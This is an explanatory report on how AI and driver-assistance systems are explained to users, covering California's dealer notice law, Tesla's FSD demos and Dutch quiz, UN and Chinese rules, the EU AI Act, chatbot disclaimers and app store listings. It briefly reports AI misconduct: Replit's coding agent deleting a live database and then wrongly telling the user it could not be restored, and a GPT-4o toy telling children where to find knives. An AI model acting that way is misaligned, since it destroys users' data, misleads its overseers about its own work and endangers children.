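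Legislators also narrowed the features the law covers. The bill originally included blind-spot monitoring, emergency braking and similar aids, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)* (2022). Motoring clubs that supported the bill cited a 2018 survey in which only one in five owners fully understood that blind-spot monitors can't detect vehicles passing at very high speed. The final law covers only Level 2 features, so it doesn't require sellers to mention that limit.

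The California Legislature's June draft added a duty for makers to send dealers recommended wording. It also added a safe harbour for dealers, meaning protection from liability under stated conditions. A dealer may reasonably rely on the maker's information, and does not violate the notice duty if the maker sends nothing or sends something inadequate. Tesla and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, opposed the bill at a hearing on 20 June. Nine days later, perhaps in response, the Legislature added a safe harbour for makers, which protects a maker that has informed the dealer if the dealer then fails to give the notice.

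Neither safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits under other laws. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noticed that the bill gave consumers no explicit right to enforce it, and Gonzalez promised a clause preserving whatever rights they already had. An early draft stated that complying was no defence to a claim of negligence or product defect. Under the final wording, compliance does not alter any existing duty of care or limit civil liability. A dealer can probably still show a jury the notice as evidence of having taken care, but can't argue that giving it to the buyer is enough to avoid liability.

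### Four sales under the California law

Suppose a maker delivers a car to a dealer without any recommended wording for the notice. The dealer can sell the car without telling the buyer anything about the system and still not violate the notice duty, even if its staff know the system well enough to write a decent notice themselves. The maker has broken the law by not supplying the wording, but its duty is to inform the dealer, so the buyer may still get no explanation. The law would arguably work better if a missing notice stopped the sale, because a dealer with unsold cars would soon press the maker for the wording.

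If the maker supplies good wording and the dealer doesn't pass it on, only the dealer is in breach. This seems fair, but it gives the maker no reason under this section to check whether its explanations reach anyone. Checking would be easy, because a modern car can show the notice on its screen the first time someone switches the feature on.

A maker that sells directly has to give the notice itself. Both safe harbours depend on the maker and dealer being separate businesses, so neither should help a company that is both, such as Tesla.

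Nobody has to give the buyer of a used car a notice. The duty covers only the sale of a "new passenger vehicle", so a dealer selling a three-year-old car with the same system doesn't have to provide one. Neither does a private owner, because the duty applies only to dealers and makers. Americans buy more than twice as many used cars as new ones. If an update later adds another Level 2 feature, the second owner may be entitled to a notice about it, but not about the features already in the car.

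There may be an odder gap for new cars, because American dealers often swap stock. If the maker informed the first dealer but the second never received the wording, both companies could argue that they complied with the literal text, the maker because it did inform "a dealer" and the second dealer because the maker sent it nothing. A court might well reject this reading. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *New California Law Regulating Semiautonomous Vehicles Effective on January 1, 2023* advises makers to send the information to all dealers in the state, which would close the gap in practice.

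The law does nothing for renters either. *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Turo, a platform on which owners rent out their cars, was due to start letting Americans search for Teslas with FSD switched on on 28 October 2026. Turo said thousands of such cars were already listed. Its chief executive, Andre Haddad, said most travellers had had little chance to try driver assistance, so many of these renters will presumably be beginners. The car's owner is not a dealer, and the renter is neither "buyer" nor "owner". Yet the rental is in practice a handover, to someone who may not know the car or the city.

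### Who checks that buyers get the notice

There is little sign that anyone enforces the notice duty. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1315 (Cabaldon)* (June 2026) summarised the law and gave only one example of enforcement, the DMV's finding against Tesla over its feature names. That finding rested on older rules. No public case over a missing delivery notice seems to exist.

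The penalties partly explain this. A breach is an infraction, like most traffic tickets, and the California Vehicle Code's general maximum fine for a first infraction is $100 before court surcharges. The threat of losing a licence would matter far more. The California DMV told dealers in February 2023 that breaking any of the new requirements counts as misleading advertising, for which they can lose their licence. But under the Code, only a breach of the rule on names and marketing counts as misleading advertising, so a dealer punished for a missing notice could contest the DMV's broader reading.

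The DMV would also have trouble finding offenders. Without a signature or a record, it can't easily tell months later whether a buyer threw the notice away or never received one. It also doesn't routinely supervise these systems. Carlson writes in *SB 572*, an analysis for the state Assembly, that the DMV neither licenses nor regulates Level 2 technology.

A bill before the California Assembly Committee on Transportation in 2026 would have the DMV consider adding questions about Level 2 systems to the driving test, including questions on the driver's legal responsibility and the systems' limits. This could reach people who later rent a car or buy one second-hand. But most drivers took their test long ago, and an exam question can't cover the particular car they are about to drive.

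### Is a salesperson like a doctor?

Makers who want to leave the explanation to sellers can borrow an argument from medicine. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states follow, the maker of a prescription drug generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, and doesn't have to warn the patient as well. A federal appeals court gave the rule its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). California's safe harbour for carmakers works in much the same way, because a maker that has informed the dealer is not in violation if the dealer doesn't pass the information on. The clause on civil liability keeps that protection from applying in a lawsuit by an injured driver.

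The rule makes sense for medicines because a doctor has years of training, knows the patient's history and can weigh the drug's risks against the alternatives. The patient also can't get the drug without a prescription, and the doctor has a professional duty to act in the patient's interest, even if that means prescribing nothing. Doctor and patient will often meet again, so the doctor can change the dose or stop the treatment if something goes wrong.

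A car salesperson knows something about the customer, but the rest of the comparison mostly fails. California licenses salespeople, but the licence is no evidence that they understand driver assistance. They work for the dealership, and those on commission may lose money if they tell a customer that a cheaper car without the feature would suit them better. Few would refuse to sell a Level 2 car to a customer who seemed likely to misuse it. They may never see the customer again after delivery, though the software keeps changing.

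Courts have also limited the rule for medicines where its reasons no longer apply. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American law, requires a warning to the patient when the maker knows or should know that doctors won't be able to reduce the risk. Mass vaccination is the usual example, because nobody assesses each patient. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court declined to apply the rule to a contraceptive that its maker had advertised directly to women. Few other states have followed New Jersey, but the reasoning applies well to carmakers, who advertise to the public and choose the names, and so can hardly claim that only the dealer communicates with the buyer.

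A closer precedent outside medicine is *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case in which California's Supreme Court allowed a supplier to rely on a business customer to pass on a warning, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relied on that customer. The court considered how serious the danger was, how likely the customer was to pass the warning on and whether the supplier could have warned people directly. Relying on a salesperson is much harder for a carmaker to justify, because it can show the driver a message on every trip, while a supplier of raw asbestos had no way to warn every worker who would later handle it.

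The comparison is stronger for some AI software. A specialist who installs a diagnostic system in a hospital, tests it on local patients and returns every month to review its errors is doing something like a doctor's job. A maker could reasonably leave much of the explaining to that specialist. A reseller that forwards a licence key by email does little more than deliver the product.

### Tesla's demonstration at delivery

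When the maker is also the seller, no information gets lost between them, and the company that knows the most about the car could explain it to the buyer in person. Tesla told legislators that it already did something like this when it opposed the California bill in 2022, citing "mandatory education on our vehicle features" when customers take possession, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)* (2022). It also called the bill a vague solution to an undefined problem.

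Press accounts describe less thorough handovers. Electrek's *Elon Musk mandates Tesla to install and demo Full Self-Driving Beta* reported in March 2024 that customers could often collect a Tesla within minutes, and that staff referred them to videos on the car's screen. The videos may have been the mandatory education, or standards may have dropped since 2022. Either way, few of these buyers probably had much chance to ask questions.

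That month Elon Musk ordered Tesla staff in North America to install the latest version of FSD and take customers on a short test ride before handing over the car. He acknowledged that this would slow deliveries, but called it a "hard requirement". Bloomberg News, which saw the memo, pointed out in *Tesla Staff Ordered to Demo Full Self-Driving Mode to Buyers* that the demonstration could help justify the price of FSD, then $12,000.

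*Elon Musk demands Tesla staff must now demonstrate self-driving tech to customers* (Hetzner, 2024) also quotes the reason Musk gave for the order in his email: "Almost no one actually realizes how well (supervised) FSD actually works." Musk was trying to correct a belief that the system was worse than it is. That is a legitimate aim, but his explanation did not mention drivers who trust FSD too much.

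Electrek saw some good in the order because customers would first experience FSD with an employee who would presumably stress that they must pay attention at all times. I think this is right as far as it goes, but the benefit depends on employees giving that warning, which Electrek only assumed they would.

A short ride is also a poor way to learn about rare failures. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 500 miles on average. About 99 in 100 five-mile rides will include no such mistake, and the customer will go home impressed. A demonstration designed to teach the system's limits would include a planned intervention or a stretch of road where the system tends to perform poorly.

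The order may not have lasted. In August 2026, Basenor's *Tesla Now Includes Employee-Escorted FSD Demo at Delivery* described such drives as new, which it would be unlikely to do if they had been mandatory since 2024. This is weak evidence, because Basenor sells Tesla accessories and relied on a single social media post.

Selling directly makes it easier to establish what buyers were told. In August 2025 a federal court in California allowed some FSD buyers to sue Tesla as a group over its claim that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Tesla argued that there was no proof they had all seen the claim. The court disagreed, as *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) explains, partly because Tesla has no independent dealers. Its Autopilot web page was typically the only written marketing that described the features in detail, so nearly everyone spending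 thousands of dollars on them had probably read it. The court added that the same channels might not have been enough against a traditional carmaker. When a carmaker sells through hundreds of independent showrooms, each buyer may have heard something different, and the carmaker can use that to resist a group claim.

### How the EU divides the job

The European Union's AI Act divides the work of explanation more carefully, at least for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops or commissions the system and markets it under its own name; the distributor, which supplies it further down the chain; and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The rules largely exclude cars because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

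If a company develops a program for ranking CVs, it is the provider and must write instructions for use (Article 13) covering the program's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the human oversight it needs. A reseller must check that the instructions and the required conformity documents come with the program (Article 24). An employer that buys the program must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).

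As in California, the European reseller's duty is limited. It must check that the instructions exist, but it doesn't have to explain them or find out whether the employer understands them. If it has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it may not supply the system until someone has fixed the problem, whereas a California dealer with no notice to hand over can still sell the car. The European approach gives the reseller a reason to press the provider for a fix, without requiring it to become an expert on the software.

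A reseller can also take on the provider's full duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it (Article 25). Software is often sold under a reseller's name, and the customer may never learn which company built it. Under this rule, a reseller that puts its name on a high-risk system has to be able to explain it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The law firm COBALT notes that separate transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Under these, providers must generally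 make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, which is useful but doesn't tell them what it gets wrong.

The Act as passed in 2024 also required providers and deployers to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly and recognise their risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Neither version covers a distributor's sales staff, the people customers are most likely to ask.

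Consumers are in a weaker position than employers under this scheme because the Act addresses the instructions for use to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use an AI system privately. The Act assumes that an organisation with trained staff stands between the provider and the people affected, but there is often no such organisation when a family buys an AI product.

### A chatbot inside a teddy bear

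FoloToy sold Kumma, a talking teddy bear, for $99. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI states that its own chatbot, ChatGPT, is not meant for children under 13. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US consumer group PIRG reported that the bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual subjects in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its policies. FoloToy withdrew the bear for a safety review and put it back on sale before the end of the month.

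FoloToy, OpenAI's customer and the toy's maker, was the company that knew children would use the model. OpenAI couldn't know what each developer would build, although FoloToy's name might have prompted it to ask. OpenAI's age limit appeared in the terms for a different product, and a parent buying a toy bear had no reason to read them. This supports holding the seller responsible, because it was best placed to see that the product didn't suit its users.

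OpenAI had more power over the toymaker it supplied than a carmaker usually has over a dealer. It could switch off the model behind toys that families already owned, and did so after PIRG published its findings. It is reasonable to ask a model maker with that much control to check who is reselling its system before a consumer group does.

However, a better explanation at the point of sale might not have helped much. PIRG found that the bear's safeguards weakened as conversations went on, so a parent who tried it for five minutes would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

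## The product as explainer: tutorials, quizzes and on-screen warnings

A maker can also build the explanation into the product, which avoids several of the problems with relying on sellers. California's delivery notice goes only to the buyer of a new car, but a lesson on the car's screen can also reach people who buy the car second-hand, rent it or borrow it. Everyone gets the same wording, however busy the showroom was. If the maker finds that a sentence confuses people, it can correct the wording in every car at once.

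Software can also keep a feature off until the driver has answered questions about it, while a salesperson on commission has little reason to do so. The maker can repeat the lesson after an update and record who completed it, and a regulator could inspect that record.

These advantages depend on the product recognising its user. If someone borrows the car and drives under the owner's profile, it will treat them as someone who has already had the lesson.

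### The Dutch activation quiz

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD on 10 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026), drivers there must complete a tutorial and a quiz before first using the system.

When a driver first tries to switch FSD on, the car shows a lesson that Tesla calls the "FSD (Supervised) Activation Tutorial". It explains what each button does and how to tell when the system is active. *First Tesla FSD Rollout in Netherlands Requires Mandatory Safety Quiz* (2026), from the fan site Tesla North, also mentions a long educational video. The driver then has to pass a two-question quiz. Stumpf's *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* includes both questions.

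The quiz begins with "Select the image where FSD (Supervised) is active". This tests whether the driver can read the display. A driver who misreads it and thinks the system is on may let go of the wheel while nothing is steering.

The other question is "Are you responsible for safe vehicle operation while FSD (Supervised) is active?" Most people could answer this without watching the tutorial, since the answer Tesla wants is obvious. A correct answer also doesn't show that a driver will pay attention, because someone can accept that a crash would be their fault and still think one so unlikely that they can safely look at their phone.

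Neither question covers when the system fails, which is a large part of a good mental model. Tesla has plenty of material for a third question. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), cites warnings in Tesla's manual that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres or mistakes, and that the system doesn't work at its best on roads with sharp bends. Traficom adds that a late reaction is a particular risk with a hands-free system because the driver first has to move their hands to the wheel, which may already be turning, while still watching the traffic. A third question could show a winding road and ask what might go wrong, which would test more than the present two do.

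Traficom said in June that users needed more information before Finland approved FSD, because the system's safety benefits depend on people understanding how it works. It was broadly positive about FSD and did not dispute those benefits.

The Dutch experience so far doesn't show whether the lesson helps. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres by mid-June "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car, or a few weeks of ordinary driving. Roughly five people die for every billion kilometres driven on Dutch roads, so we would expect only about 0.1 deaths in 24 million kilometres anyway. The cars also monitor the driver's eyes, which may well do more for safety than the quiz.

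### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Stumpf attributes the quiz to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving cars with Level 2 systems. Stumpf writes that the regulation requires drivers to be educated about a system's performance, but it requires less than that. The phrase Stumpf quotes, about avoiding "misinterpretation, overestimation, or difficulty", comes from the introduction, where it explains why drivers need suitable information. According to the next paragraph, the regulation is not meant to set requirements for drivers, and neither it nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will review and understand the material.

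The binding part requires makers to supplement the manual with clear, free information that a non-technical reader can follow. It lists ten topics, including the driver's responsibilities, the system's capabilities and limitations, and how to override it. The maker may use a document, a video or a website, and must not mislead customers about what the system can do. A maker could meet this duty with a video that few customers watch.

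UNECE also regulates what appears on the dashboard. The car must show whether the system is active, warn the driver when it detects that it has reached a limit, and report faults. Makers must design these messages to encourage drivers to understand the system's capabilities and their own tasks. The messages are useful teaching because they appear when the driver needs them. But the car can only warn about limits it detects, so it gives no warning when its cameras miss a motorcyclist, which is when the driver most needs help.

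Before the system can steer, the regulation requires that:

- the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened;
- the car can monitor the driver's attention;
- the car has detected no dangerous fault;
- the car has not detected that it is outside the system's limits;
- the other required safety systems are working.

The list does not include completing a lesson. Makers may add their own conditions, so the regulation allows Tesla's quiz but does not require it.

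Amendments to UN R171 have applied since 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). The summary in UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) describes provisions that let the car start manoeuvres itself and omit reminders to hold the wheel. It mentions no new driver training, although both changes give drivers more to understand.

The quiz may instead have come from the approval negotiations. FSD doesn't fit all the existing rules, so the Netherlands used a procedure for new technology in which the maker must show that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. RDW could have asked for a quiz at that stage, or Tesla could have offered one. RDW's public explanation of the approval emphasises driver monitoring and doesn't mention a quiz. The origin matters because a maker can more easily shorten or drop a lesson it chose to provide.

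The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and EU countries may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve it across the Union, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). They could use that vote to press for a better lesson.

### China's rule on training before use

China has gone further than UNECE. In September 2025 its industry ministry, MIIT, published a draft standard, *Intelligent and connected vehicle — Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system*. Under the draft, a car may not activate its Level 2 system until it has checked that the driver has completed training. The car must also confirm that the driver has read and understood the instructions. After each start, it must remind the driver, by the time the system is first activated, that they have to keep doing their part of the driving.

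A car can easily detect that a video has played to the end, but it is much harder to check whether the driver understood it. A maker could try to satisfy a rule requiring drivers to understand the video with anything from a demanding test to a box marked "I understand".

*Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reports that the April 2026 draft would also require cars to block the system for a set time if drivers took their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road too often. Some drivers may learn more from temporarily losing the feature than from any video. BYD, Xiaomi and Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary were among the companies that helped write the draft. These companies know how their systems fail, but they also have an interest in keeping lessons short.

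China issued the final standard in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that it requires user instructions and user training. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* says these requirements are meant to reinforce that the systems only assist the driver. The requirements will reach a very large number of people, since 70% of new passenger cars in China now have some form of Level 2 assistance.

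An official Chinese guide from 2025, gov.cn's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, covers market access, recalls and software updates for connected cars. Before an over-the-air update, the maker must explain its purpose and what will change, and the user must confirm. Unlike California's notice duty, this requirement also covers changes to existing features. But a driver can confirm an update without learning what it changes.

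### What Tesla asks of American drivers

Tesla asked much less of its American customers. In early 2026, its US support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, told owners to find the feature in a menu and read through the user agreements, but did not mention a quiz. The New Zealand edition gave essentially the same instructions in August, four months after the Dutch launch.

RDW stresses that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable. Drivers may therefore need different lessons, but that hardly explains why Americans should need a shorter one. Tesla could have adapted the quiz it had already written.

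The American page also advertised the system. Near the top, Tesla claimed that drivers using FSD have seven times fewer major and minor collisions. The page noted below this claim that drivers must supervise the system.

### What AI assistants tell new users

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its opening screen had a column headed "Limitations". There OpenAI warned that the system might produce incorrect information, harmful instructions or biased content, and that it knew little about events after 2021. The list was crude but gave new users some idea of when the system might fail. OpenAI later moved to a much emptier screen, with a line always shown under the text box telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Google and Anthropic adopted similar lines for their assistants, Gemini and Claude.

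*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, sets out 18 guidelines, which 49 designers tested on 20 products. The first two are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. An activity tracker in the study followed the first by displaying everything it measured and explaining how. For the second, the paper suggests wording that matches the system's reliability, such as a music service introducing a song with "we think you'll like". Another guideline is to notify users when the system's capabilities change.

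The guidance is harder to follow for an assistant than for a fitness tracker, which has a short list of functions, because people can ask an assistant to attempt almost anything. The standing warning does little to follow it. Users can't tell from it whether mistakes are common or rare, or whether they are more likely in arithmetic, legal citations or summaries of long documents. Because the same warning appears under every answer, it can't help users decide which answers to check.

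Assistants that act on a user's behalf give more specific warnings. OpenAI designed ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases, and to require the user to watch while it works on certain sensitive websites. But the maker has to predict which actions are risky, and users tire of frequent requests. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic warned that constant requests from its coding tool could cause "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve. It cut requests by 84% in its own use by confining the tool to a restricted area of the computer, where it could work more freely.

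### The decline of medical disclaimers

Warnings have also become rarer inside the answers. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou measured this for medicine in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 to answer 500 medical questions and interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. They then searched the answers for disclaimers that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Suggesting a visit to the doctor did not count as a disclaimer.

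The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images. Disclaimers were more common in answers about mental health than in those about emergencies, drug interactions or laboratory results, where a wrong answer can quickly do harm.

The researchers also found that models tended to include fewer disclaimers as their readings of medical images became more accurate. This could be reasonable, because a more accurate model needs to warn less often and people may learn to ignore a warning attached to every answer. But a fall to about 1% is hard to justify unless errors have become almost as rare. A better assistant would warn when an answer was particularly doubtful or a mistake particularly dangerous, and the low rate for drug interactions suggests that the 2025 models did not do this.

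The study counted only what the models wrote, not warnings elsewhere in an app, which makers still use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said in its announcement that the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Someone who asks about a rash months later may never have seen that announcement.

### Asking the assistant what it can do

Unlike a driver with a manual, a user of an AI assistant can ask it directly about its own abilities. These explanations are available at any time and fit the task at hand, but their accuracy depends partly on what the user asks.

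Questions about its features, such as whether it can open a spreadsheet, are the easiest for an assistant to answer correctly, because its maker can supply the answers. Anthropic publishes some of the standing instructions it gives Claude, which have included facts about Anthropic's products and directions to refer users to a support page for details Claude lacks. Without this information, a model must rely on training data that mostly predates its release, so it may describe an older system.

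A mistake of this kind can have serious consequences. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted a live database. It then told him that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

Questions about reliability are harder. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to estimate their chances of success on coding tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. If a model completed half its tasks, and estimated a 90% chance of success on those it completed and 80% on those it failed, its estimates would help a user choose between two tasks, but would badly mislead a user who took the 80% literally.

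Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not generally better at telling the two kinds of task apart, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. On longer tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Only some models became more realistic after failing. These models were from 2025, and their successors can do much more, but greater ability doesn't by itself make self-assessment accurate.

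Models can also give a false account of how they work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When asked for its method, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

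There is some evidence, however, that models can describe some of their own tendencies accurately. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices without ever describing the choices as risky. The models later correctly described themselves as inclined to take risks. But users may struggle to tell accurate descriptions from invented ones, because the two read much the same.

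Makers could narrow this gap by matching an assistant's wording to its actual chance of being right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations raised people's confidence but not the answers' accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike a first-run screen, this kind of explanation changes with each answer.

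### The maker still writes the lesson

The main objection to leaving the explanation to the product is that the maker decides what to include. A long or difficult lesson may put customers off, and a frank one may convince them that the feature isn't worth the money. The Dutch quiz is consistent with this worry, since it is short, is nearly impossible to fail and doesn't mention the system's weaknesses. Its question about responsibility could also help Tesla in a dispute after a crash, because the driver will have answered yes.

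A harder quiz would probably cost a carmaker little. The standard Dutch subscription is €99 a month, according to The Next Web. If a harder quiz put off 1% of 40,000 drivers, and all of them would have paid that price, Tesla would lose just under €40,000 a month. Most people who already own the car and want the feature will sit through another five minutes. A new chatbot could lose users more easily, because someone who sees a quiz on the first screen can open a rival app instead. Chatbot makers therefore have little reason to add a quiz before their rivals do, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

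Such a rule would need to cover what the lesson teaches as well as require one. Governments already set the questions in driving theory tests, and an authority that approves a car could also set the questions in an activation quiz, based on failures the maker has reported. It could also ask the maker how many people get each question wrong. RDW already requires monthly reports from Tesla on how FSD performs in the Netherlands, so adding quiz results would take little extra work.

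## The app store as explainer: listings, ratings and review

People see the lessons inside an app only after they have installed it, and sometimes only after they have paid. The store page is probably the only description that most people read before trying an AI app on a phone. Outside China, Apple and Google run nearly all of these pages. Both companies review apps before publishing them and can remove any that are misdescribed. A store can take down a false page in an afternoon, whereas California took almost five years to change Tesla's marketing.

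The stores also take up to 30% of what users pay inside the apps. This gives them the same reason to take responsibility as a car dealer. Unlike a dealer, a store can set rules for every developer who wants to reach its customers.

Some AI reaches users without a store page. The assistant described in Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers* comes with the phone's operating system. People also use chatbots through websites, or find that a messaging app they installed years ago now includes one.

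### Who writes the page

The developer writes nearly all of an app's listing. The April 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* requires developers to keep the description, screenshots and previews up to date and ensure that they accurately reflect the app's "core experience". Screenshots must show the app in use. Subtitles may not make "unverifiable product claims", which should rule out a line such as "the world's smartest AI". Developers have more room to boast in the long description, where only the general duty of accuracy applies.

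The developer then submits the app with a working account for the reviewer and notes on any feature that isn't obvious. Google asks AI developers for more. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) directs them to open every AI feature to reviewers, including paid features and those that work only in certain countries. Developers should also keep records of the harmful prompts they have tested, mainly those concerning sexual images of real people. The notice doesn't call for evidence that, for example, a homework app gets its history right.

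Age ratings also depend on the developer. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* says that Apple generates a rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire about how often each kind of sensitive content appears. 9to5Mac reported that Apple asked developers to complete a longer version by 31 January 2026 and to include what their AI assistants and chatbots produce. A game developer can count the violent scenes in a game, but how often a chatbot describes violence depends partly on what people ask it. On Google Play, the International Age Rating Coalition, a group of rating bodies, sets the rating using information from the developer.

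Since 16 November 2026, Apple has also asked developers whether their app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. If the developer answers yes, the app gets a minimum rating of 18+. Developers must answer for all their apps by 12 January 2027.

Someone who complains about an AI app may reach only its developer. Google requires apps that generate content to let users report offensive material without leaving the app, but those reports go to the developer. When Apple finds a violation, it normally gives the developer a chance to respond. According to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple may then remove the app until the developer has improved it, and can remove it immediately for egregious or repeated behaviour.

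### No general rule on errors or limits

Neither store has a general rule requiring AI apps to disclose how often they are wrong or what they cannot do. A developer can list an app's features correctly, never mention its mistakes, and still follow the rules on accurate descriptions.

In June 2024, Google told AI developers to make sure their advertisements accurately represent what their apps can do (9to5Google, 2024). Its policy on AI-generated content makes developers responsible for keeping their apps from producing offensive or deceptive material. That policy limits what the AI may produce, but it doesn't help users judge how far to trust an ordinary answer.

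Apple's closest thing to a rule on errors is in the health section of its guidelines. Apps that make accuracy claims about health measurements must disclose the data and method behind them, and Apple rejects an app if it can't validate them. The iPhone app Instant Blood Pressure shows why this matters. In a 2016 study of 85 people, Timothy Plante and colleagues found that it missed almost four in five of those with high blood pressure. The app had spent 156 days among the store's 50 best-selling apps before it disappeared in 2015. Apple now prohibits apps that claim to measure blood pressure using only the phone's sensors. But developers have to disclose their data and method only if they make an accuracy claim, so the developer of an AI symptom checker that gives no accuracy figures has much less to disclose.

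Apple already requires games that sell loot boxes, which contain random prizes, to tell players the odds of getting each type of item before they pay. Developers can state these odds exactly because they set them. An AI app has no fixed odds like these, but a store could, for example, ask developers to list a few popular tasks they know the app does badly.

The stores have been more specific about privacy. Since 13 November 2025, Apple has required apps to disclose clearly when they share personal data with an outside AI company, and to get the user's permission first. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complained that Apple kept rejecting an app for not clearly explaining what data it sent and to whom. Apple can enforce this rule fairly easily, because a reviewer only has to read the consent screen. The disclosure may help users judge the app, since many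 AI apps are a thin layer over another company's model, whose known weaknesses users can look up.

### Testing apps against their pages

The Tech Transparency Project, a research arm of the US nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, tested AI image apps twice in 2026. Google Play and Apple's App Store both ban apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. For *Broken Promises*, published in January, the group's researchers uploaded AI-generated photos of clothed women and asked the apps to undress them or put their faces on nude bodies. They identified 64 apps that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. Google Play had 55 of them and Apple's store had 47, with 38 in both.

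Many of the store pages described harmless uses. One advertised "dressing room fun", and others offered talking avatars or funny pictures of friends. But the researchers got at least one version of each app below to show a woman topless or naked.

| App | What its developer promoted | Rating on Google Play | Rating in Apple's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFace | Videos and talking avatars | 13+ | 9+ |
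| Collart | Anime art, headshots and videos | All ages | 12+ |
| RemakeFace | Face swaps for jokes and new looks | All ages | 17+ |
| Swapify | Face swaps | Everyone | 12+ |

Both versions of RemakeFace produced the same kind of nude image with no warning, yet Google Play listed the app for all ages and Apple's App Store listed it for ages 17 and over. The stores use different rating systems, which may explain part of the difference. But a parent comparing the two listings would reasonably think they were different products.

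In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* examined the top ten app store results for each of seven search terms, including "nudify" and "face swap". It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could undress women, a count that included images of women in scanty clothing. These shares can't be generalized to all AI apps because the searches targeted this kind of app. The age ratings are more informative, since they left 31 of the apps open to minors.

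The stores acted once outsiders showed them the results. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps after the January report, although the researchers counted 27, and Google removed 31. In April Apple removed another 15 and Google seven. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) noted that the companies had also run advertisements for similar apps. Google also deleted a face-swap app rated for "everyone", along with two others, after reporters from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, contacted the company.

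Evidence on AI companions is thinner. The April researchers looked at several but did not test them in conversation, where a companion's behaviour would matter most. They found that Talkie, a companion app with a 13+ rating on Google Play, refused to remove a woman's top in a photo but readily replaced it with a bikini.

Privacy labels have the same weakness as age ratings, because developers fill them in themselves. In *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Google objected that a company's policy may cover many products while a label covers one. That criticism is fair, and some of the labels may have been right. The comparison also doesn't show what data the apps actually sent.

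### Apps that change after approval

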